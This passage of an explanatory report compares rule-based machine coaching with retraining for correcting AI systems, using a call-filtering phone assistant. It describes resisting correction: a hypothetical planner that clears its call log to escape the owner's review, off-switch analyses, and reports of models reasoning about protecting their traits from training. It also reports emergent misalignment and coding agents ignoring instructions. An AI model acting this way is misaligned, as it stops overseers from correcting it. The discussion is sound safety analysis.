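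Too many confirmations would tire the coach, so the assistant could save the more detailed ones for doubtful translations. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected two collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas, using a language model to look for faulty translations. On one set, the model wrongly flagged only about 3 percent of the correct translations. An assistant using such a model would rarely bother the coach about a correct translation, but we can't tell from this rate how many faulty ones it would miss.

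### Facts that don't mean what their labels say

Even if a coach confirms every rule, the system can make wrong decisions because the facts have the wrong meanings, as with the car that reported red lights instead of pedestrians. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The network that detects meetings and performances from sound could likewise label each as the other, and the phone would still be silent whenever it should be.

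*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example with four digits, in which the network can swap 1 and 2 and still satisfy all the addition constraints it learned from. The paper suggests a useful first test, which is to swap the names of two concepts and check whether the rules still agree with all the training examples. If they do, training can't distinguish the two concepts. If every such swap makes the rules disagree with some example, the concepts may still be wrong, because the network could have mixed up more than two of them.

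An even simpler failure is for a network to satisfy the rules trivially, without learning the concepts at all (*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, 2026). For example, a network that never reports a meeting can never violate the rule that meetings require silence. This is mainly a danger when the rules provide most of the training signal and labelled examples are few.

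*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) explains that swapped labels cause errors only in later tasks that reuse the concepts. Applying new advice is such a task. Suppose the owner says that the spouse may interrupt meetings but not performances. If the labels for meetings and performances are swapped, the phone will ring in the theatre and stay silent in the office when the spouse calls, even though the advice was right and was translated faithfully.

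The new rule also makes it possible to correct the fault, because a call from the spouse now requires different decisions in a meeting and at a performance. If the owner reports that the phone should have been silent in the theatre, the only remaining explanation is that the owner was at a performance and not in a meeting, so training can begin to separate the two. The phone may ring during several performances before the fault is corrected.

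An owner could find the fault earlier by reading the explanations for correct decisions, but Marconato and colleagues warn that researchers and users are likely to assume a concept means what its name suggests.

When the owner notices the wrong label and says "That was a performance", the remark is a labelled example, which is much more informative for training the network than a complaint about ringing. The assistant should store the remark with the recording and use them to retrain the network.

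Handschuh and colleagues use a safeguard that is available for text but not for sound. When a language model extracts facts from documents, they have it quote the passage that supports each fact, and a program checks that the quotation occurs in the document. The rules can then reject facts without a genuine quotation. The program can't detect when the model has misunderstood a real quotation, but the coach can read the passage and judge whether it supports the fact.

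### Correcting the concepts directly

Concept bottleneck models let people correct facts instead of rules. In these models, a network first identifies concepts that people can name, and a simple second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A user can change a concept and see the new prediction. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model wrongly detects dots in an image of unmarked skin, and the user switches "dots" off. Unlike a coach's rule, this correction applies only to the current image.

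Correct concepts can improve predictions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened every concept that the dataset listed as present in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5 to 83.2 percent on a collection of bird photographs. On the bird photographs, the change also altered 10 percent of the previously correct predictions.

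The gain depended on whether the network's concepts matched their names. In a control without that match, accuracy on the birds fell to 53.5 percent with correction, far below the accuracy without it. If a network's "striped chest" concept represents something else, a user who correctly reports a striped chest can make the prediction worse.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a network describes an image in words before a second model classifies it. Adding one relevant concept to the description raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose the concept from the correct class, which a real user often doesn't know, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

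Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the idea on 705 people. In their first study, 363 participants judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent. The model was right about 80 percent of the emails, and its concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". Participants were correct 76 percent of the time without help and 81 percent when they saw only the model's answer. They reached 83 percent when they also saw the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.

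Seeing the concepts helped participants most on emails the model got wrong. On those emails, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were correct 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer. Participants who could change concepts mainly changed ones the model had detected wrongly.

In the second study, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart, a less familiar task with features that are easier to verify, such as a white throat. Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues found that correcting concepts helped when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people used the feature. "In a meeting" is easy to identify, at least for an owner who was there, but "sounds stressed" would not be.

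Some changes are meant as experiments rather than corrections. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, about half of the changes corrected errors, and in the rest participants adjusted features of the case. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly did the latter too, and it seems to have helped them understand how the model behaved. An assistant that treated every change as a new training label would learn false facts from people who were only experimenting. The assistant should instead ask whether its owner is correcting the record of what happened or exploring what would have happened otherwise, and train the network only on the corrections.

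## Choosing between advice and retraining

A person can correct an AI system by giving it a reason, as in machine coaching, or examples, as in retraining. Some learning programs use examples to adjust readable rules instead of weights. Michael uses one such program to show how much a set of examples can leave undetermined.

### One error, corrected in two ways

On Michael's imagined overseas trip, the spouse is the only person who calls between midnight and six, and the owner always answers. A learning assistant could fit this record by adding an exception for the spouse's number to the ringing rule, r6, or by dropping the night-time rule, r3. Suspending r3 whenever the owner is abroad would fit just as well. The three changes agree about every call on the trip and disagree once the owner is home:

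| Change | Stranger, 3 a.m. | Spouse, 3 a.m. | Spouse, Tuesday meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for the spouse's number in r6 | silent | rings | rings quietly |
| Drop r3 | rings | rings | silent |
| Suspend r3 abroad | silent | silent | silent |
| Add r7, from the owner's advice | silent | rings | rings quietly |

More calls of the same kind would not help the assistant choose. To find out whether strangers may interrupt, it would have to let a stranger's call ring at 3 a.m. and see whether the owner minded. The advice "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" rules out the second and third rows of the table without any experiment.

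The exception in r6 and rule r7 both make the phone ring when the spouse calls, but with r6 the assistant still wrongly concludes that it may not interrupt the owner. If another rule declines calls by text message whenever the assistant may not interrupt, the spouse will get a refusal while the phone is ringing. Rule r7 corrects the conclusion itself, so it also corrects everything that depends on it.

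A better learner could assume from the start that the caller matters more than the country, or it could ask for the reason, but that would already be a form of coaching.

Suppose the spouse's phone breaks and they make a video call from a borrowed one. Rule r7 doesn't apply to the unknown number, so the owner would like the assistant to recognise the spouse's face. Advice is useless here because the owner can recognise the face but can't explain how. A video frame is about a million numbers, which change with the light, the angle or a new haircut. A description such as "brown eyes and a beard" fits many people, and the assistant would need a trained network to detect even those features.

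Recognizing a caller's face is easy to teach with examples. The developer starts with a network already trained on many faces to produce similar outputs for pictures of the same person. The owner adds a few labelled photographs, and the network can then match the caller to them. The owner still needs a rule for whether that caller may interrupt a meeting.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Advice | Retraining |
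|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A reason, or an objection to one | Labelled examples, ranked answers or a reward |
| How far the change reaches | Situations that meet the rule's conditions | Any input the network handles in a similar way |
| Side effects | Only where the rule applies | Possible anywhere |
| Speed | Works from the next decision | Minutes to weeks, plus testing |
| Undo | Remove the rule and restore the old priorities | Restore the old weights and repeat later training |
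| Range of tasks | Those whose facts and reasons people can name | Almost any, given enough examples or a usable reward |

The most important difference between advice and retraining is which inputs a correction can affect. Rule r7 applies only to calls from the spouse's number, so it can't change what happens to any other call. The owner can be sure of this without testing any calls. The owner can't be as sure about a step of gradient descent, because it usually changes weights that the network uses for every input.

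Retraining's broad effects also make it valuable. After retraining on a few photographs, the network also recognises the spouse in sunglasses, although nobody mentioned sunglasses. Rules don't generalise in this way, so an owner who permits calls from the spouse's number has to give more advice when the number changes.

Undoing one correction among many is also harder in a network. A developer who has trained in fifty corrections, one after another, and wants to remove the tenth can restore the weights from before it, but must then repeat the forty that followed. Some methods store each change as a separate add-on to the network, which makes removal easier as long as later changes weren't trained on top of it.

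### What else changes in a language model

Fine-tuning is the retraining of a finished network on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Researchers have long known that it can make a network lose old abilities, which they call forgetting. Average test scores can hide this loss. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and fine-tuning makes it lose 100 of those correct answers and gain 100 others. Its score stays the same, but a user who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off.

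Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted lost and gained answers separately. They also subtracted the losses that lucky guessing would explain. With k options per question, and accuracies a before and b after training, that share is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

In the example, with four options, this comes to about 13 questions, so about 87 of the 100 losses are real. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had led them to expect. Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic, and the greatest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge.

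Retraining can cause losses that the usual tests don't measure. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal or medical material, with 60,000 examples in the main training set for each field. After training on legal texts, one model with 80 billion weights improved slightly on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its score for working reliably in several languages fell by 16.4 percent. Training on ranked answers did less damage than training on example answers, and no remedy worked for every ability.

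Mixing some of the original training data into the new examples greatly reduces forgetting, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). This requires access to that data or a substitute, which a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have.

Retraining a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

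*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families and sizes, even when the training changes only a very small add-on to the network. Insecure code is a deliberately harmful lesson, so an owner who trains a model to be quieter during meetings has little reason to expect the same result. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to foresee the effect, which is worrying even for ordinary corrections. The paper suggests that the effect occurs because, although a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution for the network.

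*Model editing* is meant to avoid such spread by changing only the weights needed to alter one fact. It is the type of weight change most like a single piece of advice, but it works less well than standard tests suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared those tests with more realistic ones. On one collection of questions, an editing method called MEND succeeded 97 percent of the time in the standard test but 29 percent in the more realistic one. The rates for another method, ROME, were 96 and 74 percent.

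A coached system also needs many corrections, and edits accumulate. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, made 1,000 edits in a row to two models with 7 billion weights each. In three of five pairings of model and editing method, the edited model did no better than random guessing on a general multiple-choice exam. The standard measure of edit success remained perfect throughout.

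Even an edited model whose exam score stayed exactly the same became worse at choosing between conflicting documents. Anand gave the models questions whose answers nobody had edited, along with three documents, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The model answered 59 percent correctly before the edits and 47 percent after edits with the gentlest method.

These models were small and the test was deliberately hard, and editing methods are improving. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to repeated edits disrupting a few dominant patterns in the weights. By protecting these patterns, they largely preserved the models' general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. The Australian pathology logs are on about the same scale, but the pathologists could see which stored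 cases a rule would change before they accepted it.

### Learning from experience and from instruction

Michael considers the difference between induction and instruction more basic than the difference between storing knowledge as rules and storing it as weights. Induction relies on the system's own experience, and instruction relies on what someone tells it. A system with only induction has to rediscover much of what others already know, while a system with only instruction can't check or extend what people tell it.

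The same rule can be learned from data or stated by the user, and its source affects what should count as evidence against it. For example, if the assistant has learned from its log that the spouse usually calls at night, it should revise that rule after twenty calls at lunchtime. But if the owner has said that the spouse may interrupt meetings, the permission still holds even if the spouse doesn't call during the next twenty meetings, because the owner never said how often the spouse would call.

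Michael makes a similar point about systems whose rules use the output of a network. The developer can treat the rules as a description of the world or as a statement of what the user wants. This choice changes how the system learns, even though its parts and connections stay the same. A policy should therefore record where each rule came from as well as what it requires.

He leaves open when instruction should override experience. For preferences, it usually should, because the owner is the authority. For facts, experience may be more reliable. If the owner says that their mother never calls during working hours and the log has six such calls, the assistant should believe the log. The answer is less clear when an owner who has banned night calls answers ten in a row, because they may have changed their mind or may have had a bad week. The assistant should then ask the owner rather than cancel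 the ban.

### Methods that use both reasons and examples

Guid, Pavlič and Možina (2019), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Argument-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, used argument-based machine learning, which attaches people's reasons to training examples, to predict whether 325 Slovenian companies had good or bad credit scores. The program works in a loop:

1. It learns a set of rules from the data.
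2. It finds the company its rules predict worst and asks a person why that company has the score it has.
3. It looks for counterexamples, companies that fit the person's reason but have the opposite score.
4. The person explains the difference or accepts the counterexample as an exception.
5. The program attaches the improved reason to the company and learns its rules again.

Suppose a student says that a company has a good score because its equity ratio is high, meaning its owners finance a large share of its assets. The program finds from the data that the best threshold for "high" is 40 percent. Of the companies above that threshold, 51 have good scores and 14 have bad ones. The program rates the reason at 0.77 on a scale that rewards accuracy but discounts small samples. When the student adds that short-term assets also comfortably cover short-term debts, the rating rises to 0.84.

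The program can then build on those reasons. It found a rule rated 0.98 that lowered the equity threshold to 30 percent, set a threshold for the other ratio and required a net income above €122,640. The program used the data to turn the student's ideas into exact numbers, which people are bad at. But the student never mentioned net income, and in machine coaching the stored rule would have contained only what the coach said.

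The loop is also good at finding missing concepts. In ten rounds with a financial expert, it prompted him to introduce nine new measures, such as the ratio of debt to assets. A bank with years of records could supply enough data for this method, but a phone's owner could never supply enough calls.

*Explanatory interactive learning* is closer to retraining. The learner shows a prediction with an explanation, and a person can correct either. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) deals mainly with predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. Suppose the face network correctly recognises the spouse, but its explanation highlights a red scarf. The owner marks the scarf as irrelevant. The program then makes several copies of the photograph with the scarf replaced, labels them all as the spouse, and adds them to the training data.

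If the developer can compute gradients through the network, a penalty can do the same job without copies. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes this option, which in simplified form is

L = prediction loss + λ Σ (mᵢ gᵢ)².

Here gᵢ measures how strongly pixel i affects the output, and mᵢ is 1 for pixels the owner marked irrelevant and 0 for the rest. A larger λ increases the penalty for relying on the scarf, but the network can still use it, whereas a condition deleted from a rule no longer has any effect.

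Markos and colleagues distinguish this method from machine coaching on the same basis. The person's explanation produces more data for an opaque model but never becomes part of the model. The explanations of the network's decisions can also mislead. A separate program usually produces them by probing the network from outside, so the owner may object to a reason that the network didn't use. Early in training, these explanations can be arbitrarily bad. For a face, though, this method is about as close as an owner can get to giving a reason.

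### Language models that take written corrections

People can correct a language model without changing its weights by including the correction in the text it receives with each task. This has become a common way to direct *coding agents*, language models that edit software and run commands with little supervision. Developers write lasting instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such files in 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active projects.

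A developer can write "never commit credentials" without knowing how the model works, as McCarthy intended for his Advice Taker, but the agent may not obey.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one easily checked instruction to the files for 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put a particular comment at the start of every Python function it added or changed. They tried the instruction as a direct order, as an order with a reason, as an if-then sentence and as a prohibition. These are the shares of sessions in which every function had the comment:

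| Model | Direct order | With a reason | If-then | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0% |

The results in the if-then column are a problem for coaching, because advice such as "when my spouse calls" is naturally conditional. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent may overlook a condition because it must first judge whether its own action meets that condition. They used only one sentence for each style, so some of the gap may come from the particular wording. Newer models may also do better, since the more capable Claude model followed instructions more often and was less sensitive to wording.

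Results from real projects are similar. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote automatic checks for instructions in such files and applied them to changes that agents had made. Agents always followed 54 percent of the 2,053 instructions and never followed 37 percent, with an average compliance of 60 percent. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions came up in three changes or fewer, and in a sample of the checks, only 71 percent tested the instruction correctly. Still, if an agent has ignored an instruction several times, repeating it may not be enough.

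Agents can also follow instructions too closely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file over the current code in about 90 percent of choices. Adding one sentence to the file raised the share of choices in which the agents followed the code from 4 to 91 percent.

Corrections that users make in conversation raise a further problem, because the agent has to save them and find them again later. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected real corrections from work with coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks:

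| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 32% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory program | 43% |
| The relevant corrections, written as rules | 54% |
| All the corrections, written as rules | 55% |
| Rules with a stated scope and checks during the work | 70% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, so the amount of text alone did not explain the agents' failures. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Others recognised a preference but put finishing the task first. Checks helped because a program examined the work and sent it back.

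The wording of the note also matters. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) used a language model to turn corrections into short commands and supplied each command just before the step where it applied. Compliance reached 95 percent, compared with 55 percent when the agent received excerpts from old conversations. When an earlier version of their program supplied both commands and raw corrections, the agent followed the commands but often ignored the corrections. They designed the test themselves and ran its 71 scenarios with simulated tools, so compliance would probably be lower in daily work.

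Written notes keep a major advantage of advice because people can read and repair them. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent had derived a guideline from its own experience for reading long lists: keep requesting pages until one has fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the real limit was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The researchers reworded the guideline to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page is empty, and the agent succeeded again. The original guideline was faulty even though many separate episodes had supported it.

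Users can remove a note more reliably by deleting it from the file themselves than by leaving it to the agent. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved a user's claim and later relied on it. Asking the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation, and reduced later failures from about 36 to 30 percent. But roughly three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

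### A rule is stronger than an instruction

When a call meets the conditions of r7 and no higher-priority rule overrides it, the assistant always concludes that it may interrupt, because the procedure that computes its conclusions allows no other result. A written instruction only makes the desired behaviour more likely. An agent that follows an instruction in 78 percent of sessions has about an 8 percent chance of following it in all of ten independent sessions.

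The guarantee covers only the step from facts to conclusion, so a wrong fact or a mistranslated sentence can still lead to a wrong decision. Within that limit, though, the owner needs to give the advice only once.

Developers can get part of this guarantee for a language model by placing checks outside it. *ContextCov* (2026) turns the instructions in an agent's file into small programs that inspect its commands and code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a compliance rate of 88 percent for this method, against 67 percent for the same rules in the prompt alone. Some instructions, such as a ban on a certain command, are easy to check mechanically. For others, ContextCov has to use a language model to judge compliance, so the guarantee no longer holds for them.

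Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models shows that writing a correction in plain language doesn't by itself make it advice in Michael's sense. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026 that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The company calls the document a crucial part of training and warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it to produce training examples and to rank responses. The reasons thus reach the model through its weights, so deleting a sentence from the document would not change a model already in use until Anthropic retrained it.

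A model's tendency to follow written instructions also comes from training, and further training could weaken it. In Michael's terms, the model takes instruction but learned to do so by induction. A rule-based assistant follows advice because its developer built it to.

### What rules alone would cost

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks. They hold conversations, interpret images and write large amounts of software. No rule-based system comes close on these tasks, and nobody knows how to write rules that would replace the networks. A developer who used only rules would have no coding agent, and their phone assistant couldn't understand its owner's voice or recognise a meeting from its sound.

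How much is lost by using rules depends on the task. Pathology laboratories lose little, because their analysers already deliver named measurements and their experts can give reasons for each comment. A call filter that uses the clock, the calendar and the caller's number also loses little. Rules alone are not a serious option when the input is speech, pictures or free text, or when the output is a program or an essay.

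In such systems, rules can still limit what the network is allowed to do. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a file without permission, because a program can observe the attempt. The elegance of the agent's code will still depend on training and on instructions the agent usually follows, since a rule can't enforce it.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Find out where the error arose. If a fact was wrong, repair its source. If a network supplied the fact, save the input with the correct label for retraining.
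2. Try to state the correction in one sentence, using facts that the system already records. If this works and rules make the decision, add the sentence as a rule and rerun the stored cases.
3. If a language model makes the decision, add the sentence to its instructions, preferably as a direct order. Then test it on random past tasks to which it applies. For a 5 percent target, it needs the same clean run of 59 as a coached policy.
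4. If a single violation would do serious harm, don't rely on the instruction. Put a check outside the model, or withhold the permission it would need to cause the harm.
5. Retrain if nobody can put the correction into words, or if the model keeps failing at something that no outside check can enforce. Mix in older training data, keep the previous weights, and test abilities that have nothing to do with the correction.
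6. Keep the written correction and the test cases after retraining, because the next version of the model may need them again.

Suppose a coding agent has published a password along with its code. The developer can state the correction in a sentence, so there's no need to start with retraining. "Never commit credentials" belongs in the instruction file, but another leak could do serious damage, so a program should also scan every change and block any that contains a password. A scan can't help much if the same agent writes confusing error messages. The developer can instead describe the preferred style in the file, add a few good examples, and consider fine-tuning only if the messages stay confusing across many projects.

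## Judging whether people remain in control

A coached system applies its rules every time, so coaching might also keep people in control of a system after they have come to depend on it. Michael makes a claim of this kind in his 2021 chapter, where he describes transparency as a way for people to gain back some of the control they have ceded to machines. He expects them to guide, evaluate and monitor autonomous systems by exchanging explanations with them. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

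1. The coach sees the reasons that the system actually used.
2. Advice that the system accepts takes effect wherever it applies.
3. Nothing in the system weighs whether people should revise it.
4. People notice its errors and know better.
5. The people who are able to coach it are the people who should.

### Seeing the reasons and changing them

When a rule-based phone assistant explains why it silenced a call, it reports the rules it applied. Many neural systems can't do this. Their explanations may come from a decision tree trained to imitate the network, as Michael describes, so a person may object to a reason the network never used.

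But even a rule-based system has to choose what to tell people, which is where the first premise is weakest. Michael wants explanations to fit the listener. An assistant that advises against milk should mention dairy to a vegan and lactose to someone who can't digest it. Suppose the only rule it used was about lactose, but it tells a vegan about dairy because that seems more relevant to her. If she later tells it that she has given up veganism, it will still advise against milk, and she won't know why. The assistant can avoid this by adapting only the wording and taking the content from the argument it used. The coach should also be able to see the whole argument on request. If a neural network supplied the facts that the argument starts from, the explanation stops at those facts, and their labels may be wrong.

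The second premise holds for Michael's rules unless a higher-priority rule overrides the advice. But advice can also change the outcome when the rules conflict over whether its conditions hold. For example, the two unranked rules about repeated calls and meetings leave the phone ringing quietly when someone calls for the third time during a meeting. Suppose the owner now adds, "When you may interrupt me, don't turn the volume down."

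On the next such call, the assistant still can't establish that it may interrupt, so it can't apply the new rule. But the argument for "may interrupt" remains undefeated, and the new rule, which builds on that argument, outranks the rule that lowers the volume. The assistant therefore abstains on the volume too, and the phone rings at its usual volume in the middle of the meeting, which the owner never asked for. A program can find every such case among the stored calls, so the problem is manageable if somebody looks for it.

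### Whether the system has a reason to resist

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), arguing that a rational agent has a default incentive to resist correction. It judges possible futures by how well they serve its current goal, and a future in which somebody has changed that goal usually scores badly. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

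This argument also applies to systems without neural networks. A phone assistant might have a symbolic planner, a program that searches through sequences of actions for the one with the best predicted result. The assistant's goal is to minimize the owner's interruptions this month. Its readable rules state that the owner reviews the call log on Sundays, that reviews lead to new permissions, and that permissions lead to interruptions. It can also clear the log to save space.

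| Plan | What the planner predicts | Interruptions this month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the log | The owner finds the spouse's silenced calls and permits them | 14 |
| Clear the log on Saturday | The owner finds nothing to correct | 5 |

The planner clears the log because doing so avoids nine interruptions, and it could explain this choice perfectly. It has no fear of being changed or wish to survive. The incentive arises because the planner compares future outcomes, predicts that advice will change them, and has an action that can keep the advice from arriving.

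Michael's call assistant only derives conclusions from the facts about the current call. It does not compare how next month would go with and without the spouse rule, so it has no basis for preferring either. The third premise holds for this assistant because it follows rules without pursuing a goal that depends on future outcomes. The planner would have been no more open to revision if its goal had been written in symbols.

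Other researchers have tried to keep the goal and remove the incentive. Soares and colleagues analysed an agent that acts once, sees whether a person has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Its normal goal gives it a score U_N, and shutting down gives it a score U_S. To make it indifferent to the button, one adds a bonus to U_S whenever someone presses it:

bonus = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed],

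where both averages assume the same first action. If finishing the job is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1, the bonus is 9, and the agent gains nothing by preventing the press. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would cost even a little effort, the agent leaves it loose. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to preserve people's ability to correct it, and none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

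*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, makes the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot believes that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it first waits for the person, who stops it whenever the action is bad, waiting is worth 6. In general, for an action of uncertain value U and a person who never errs,

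E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so the robot never loses by leaving the off switch to the person.

The robot has less reason to wait if the person sometimes errs. If they make the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which is better than acting as long as they err less than 40 percent of the time. But if the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time. The robot's decision to defer depends on a calculation whose answer can change as it learns. The call assistant makes no such calculation, so growing confidence can't stop it from accepting advice.

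A developer can lose this advantage in several ways. Even without any goal, a policy can block revision if the program consults it before accepting advice. For example, the owner might say "Ignore requests after midnight" to stop colleagues from asking for favours, and then find that the assistant ignores the owner's own correction at 3 a.m. The procedure that accepts advice therefore has to stay outside the policy, where no rule can switch it off.

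A later improvement can also give a program a goal. Michael thinks machines should take into account how their explanations affect what happens next, which he calls *introspective forecasting*. If a program predicts how its coach will react to each explanation, and a developer also rewards it for drawing few objections, the reward favors explanations that nobody will question. Michael's own learner is safe from this because it treats a lack of objections as a signal to stop, not as a reward, and it has to report exactly the rules it used.

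It is harder to rule out that a trained network compares outcomes in this way, because nobody can check by reading the network. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will affect later models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes an account of one training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether its answer would protect one of its traits from training, though Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned.

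A network that only listens for meetings gives little cause for such worries. A language model that translates the owner's advice or carries out the assistant's tasks gives more, because it handles the corrections that are supposed to control it. Developers have to test the third premise again whenever they add a planner, a reward or a language model, which they will often want to do because rules alone can do much less.

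### Whether people know better

Michael hopes for machines with superhuman abilities in organising data and human-level abilities in communicating. People coaching such machines would often be less well informed than the system they correct. A coach may reject a sound conclusion because it looks strange, and under Michael's protocol the coach's judgement overrides the system's.

Coaches can also miss an error because the system's advice has hidden it. In one of Michael's examples, a machine helps a civil servant decide how often to collect a neighbourhood's rubbish. It suggests three options: three collections a week because the neighbourhood produces more rubbish than others, one because residents haven't paid their fees, or the usual two. The first option relies on a prediction that the neighbourhood will keep producing more. If the civil servant chooses it, residents may throw more away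 because the truck comes more often. The prediction then comes true, and the civil servant sees no mistake to correct. The machine also influences the decision by choosing which options to list.

Part of the answer is to let the machine object as well. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues observe in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that researchers seldom consider a machine contesting a person's assumptions. Before storing a new rule, a coached system could show the coach any evidence against it. For the rubbish collection, it could also compare the neighbourhood with a similar one where the schedule stayed the same. The coach would still make the final decision, even when mistaken, so a system can pass every test of human control and still make bad decisions.

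### Who gets to coach

A phone's owner is the right person to coach it, though callers also have an interest in getting through. A bank's loan system, by contrast, can be coached by the bank's credit officers but not by the applicants, who have the most to lose. Better coaching tools would therefore give the bank more control over the system without giving the applicants any.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a study of public AI, draws on earlier work that makes the same point about human oversight in general. According to the study, a "human in the loop" is insufficient if the people subject to a decision have no exchange with the people who control the system. Those subject to the decision also need a justification for it as well as an explanation of how the system reached it, because they want to show that the decision was inappropriate.

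Applicants shouldn't be able to add rules directly, or they could grant themselves loans. Natarajan and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate a system with incorrect advice, so the system has to assess how credible each adviser is. It would be better for applicants to submit objections to a named official, who has to accept each one as advice or explain the refusal. Many applicants will need help with this. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders who scrutinise AI in court, includes third parties who represent affected people among those who may contest a system.

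### Power, time and attention

Being able to correct a system's future decisions through coaching doesn't guarantee being able to stop what it is already doing. Suppose an assistant is sending a message to 200 people, one per second, and after 20 seconds its owner notices that the message contains the owner's home address. The owner adds a rule against sharing the address. If the assistant checks its policy before every message, the rule stops the remaining 180. If it decided once and put all the messages in a queue, the remaining 180 still go out, even though the system accepted the advice at once and will follow it in future decisions.

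A developer should have the system recheck the policy before each step it can't undo, and provide a stop control that doesn't depend on the policy. Neither safeguard helps if a single step does all the damage, so a person has to approve that step beforehand.

Natarajan and colleagues distinguish systems by who makes the decision. A program that recommends videos decides what to show, and people's corrections only influence it. A program that warns a physician about prescribing oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury leaves the decision to the physician, who may know that relieving acute pain matters more. A coached phone is like the video program, because its owner determines its policy but doesn't make the decision about each call.

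Having the physician decide only helps if the physician has time to think. If a company's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes one minute, reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. With only two reviewers, the company would have the same power to revise the system but would check less than a tenth of its decisions.

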